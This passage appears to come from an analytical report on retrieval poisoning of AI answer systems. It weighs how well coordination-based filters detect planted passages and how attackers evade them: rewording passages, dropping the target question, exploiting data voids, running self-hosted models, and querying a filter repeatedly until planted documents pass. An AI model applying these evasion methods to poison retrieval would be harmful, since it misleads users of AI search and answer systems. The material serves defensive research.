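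Filters that compare passages may also be harder to evade than filters that judge them one at a time. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the target question from the planted passages, RAGuard, which judges passages separately, missed most of them. Among the filters that compare passages, RAGDefender missed 17%, up from 4.5%, and TrustRAG's clustering missed 7%, up from none. But RAGDefender also removed 11.7% of genuine passages, up from 2.5%.

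Agreement is an imperfect signal of coordination because genuine sources agree too. An operator only needs to make planted sources no more alike than ordinary reports about the same event. Lee and Kim's strictest cutoff, which flagged almost no legitimate pairs, missed 98% of the reworded groups.

Operators can still struggle to keep automatically written posts consistent. Some PromptPasta accounts praised a television presenter in one post and attacked her in another. In July 2025, when the administration said it would not release a supposed list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients, part of the network defended the decision and part condemned it. Checking can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. When Lee and Kim examined 100 of their finished groups by hand, only 76 met their strict standard for supporting the planted answer.

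Getting retrieved is easier in laboratory tests than on the web. About four of Lee and Kim's six reworded passages typically reached the final ten, but they did not have to get through the initial search. On the web, a crawler first has to find a page, and a search engine has to rank it above many others. Despite its enormous output, the Pravda network hardly appeared among the citations that Maristany de las Casas collected. The difficulty comes from competition with other pages, so a data void, where few pages cover a topic, removes much of it.

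The third requirement often doesn't apply, since *DenialRAG* and several other attacks use a single planted document. Planting many documents matters more when a system takes a vote among its sources or when someone wants to change what a model learns in training. A coordination detector is therefore better suited to those cases than to a single page on an obscure subject.

Generating text takes little computing, which weakens the argument further. Lee and Kim report that generating their passages took about 48 hours of computing on high-end chips. The main benchmark contains 17,892 passages, so each took less than ten seconds. They used a small open model that anyone can download. An AI company can't cut off an operator by closing its account if the operator runs its own model. Recorded Future (2025) reports that CopyCop, a Russian network of websites, runs its own models based on Meta's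 Llama 3.

Language models do less to help operators acquire identities. An operator still needs domains or accounts, and those with a long, credible history take time to build or money to buy. None of these studies measured how much time or money operators need. It may be little, since the Chinese promotion network placed articles in AI answers through accounts with almost no followers.

An attacker with access to a filter can also test it repeatedly with little effort. Kumar and Sahaym allowed a simulated attacker up to 500 attempts per document to find wording that their own experimental filter would accept, and 97.7% of the planted documents got through. Whoever runs a filter could make this harder by limiting how many queries each user can send and by not revealing which documents the filter removed.

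A detector that operators can evade may still be worth running if evading it forces them to publish less. Facebook's CopyCatch limited operators in this way. TeleTwin's quiet campaigns similarly avoided notice by posting about their story a quarter as often as the others. Such a limit would restrict a campaign that depends on volume, but not an operator who needs only one page in a data void.
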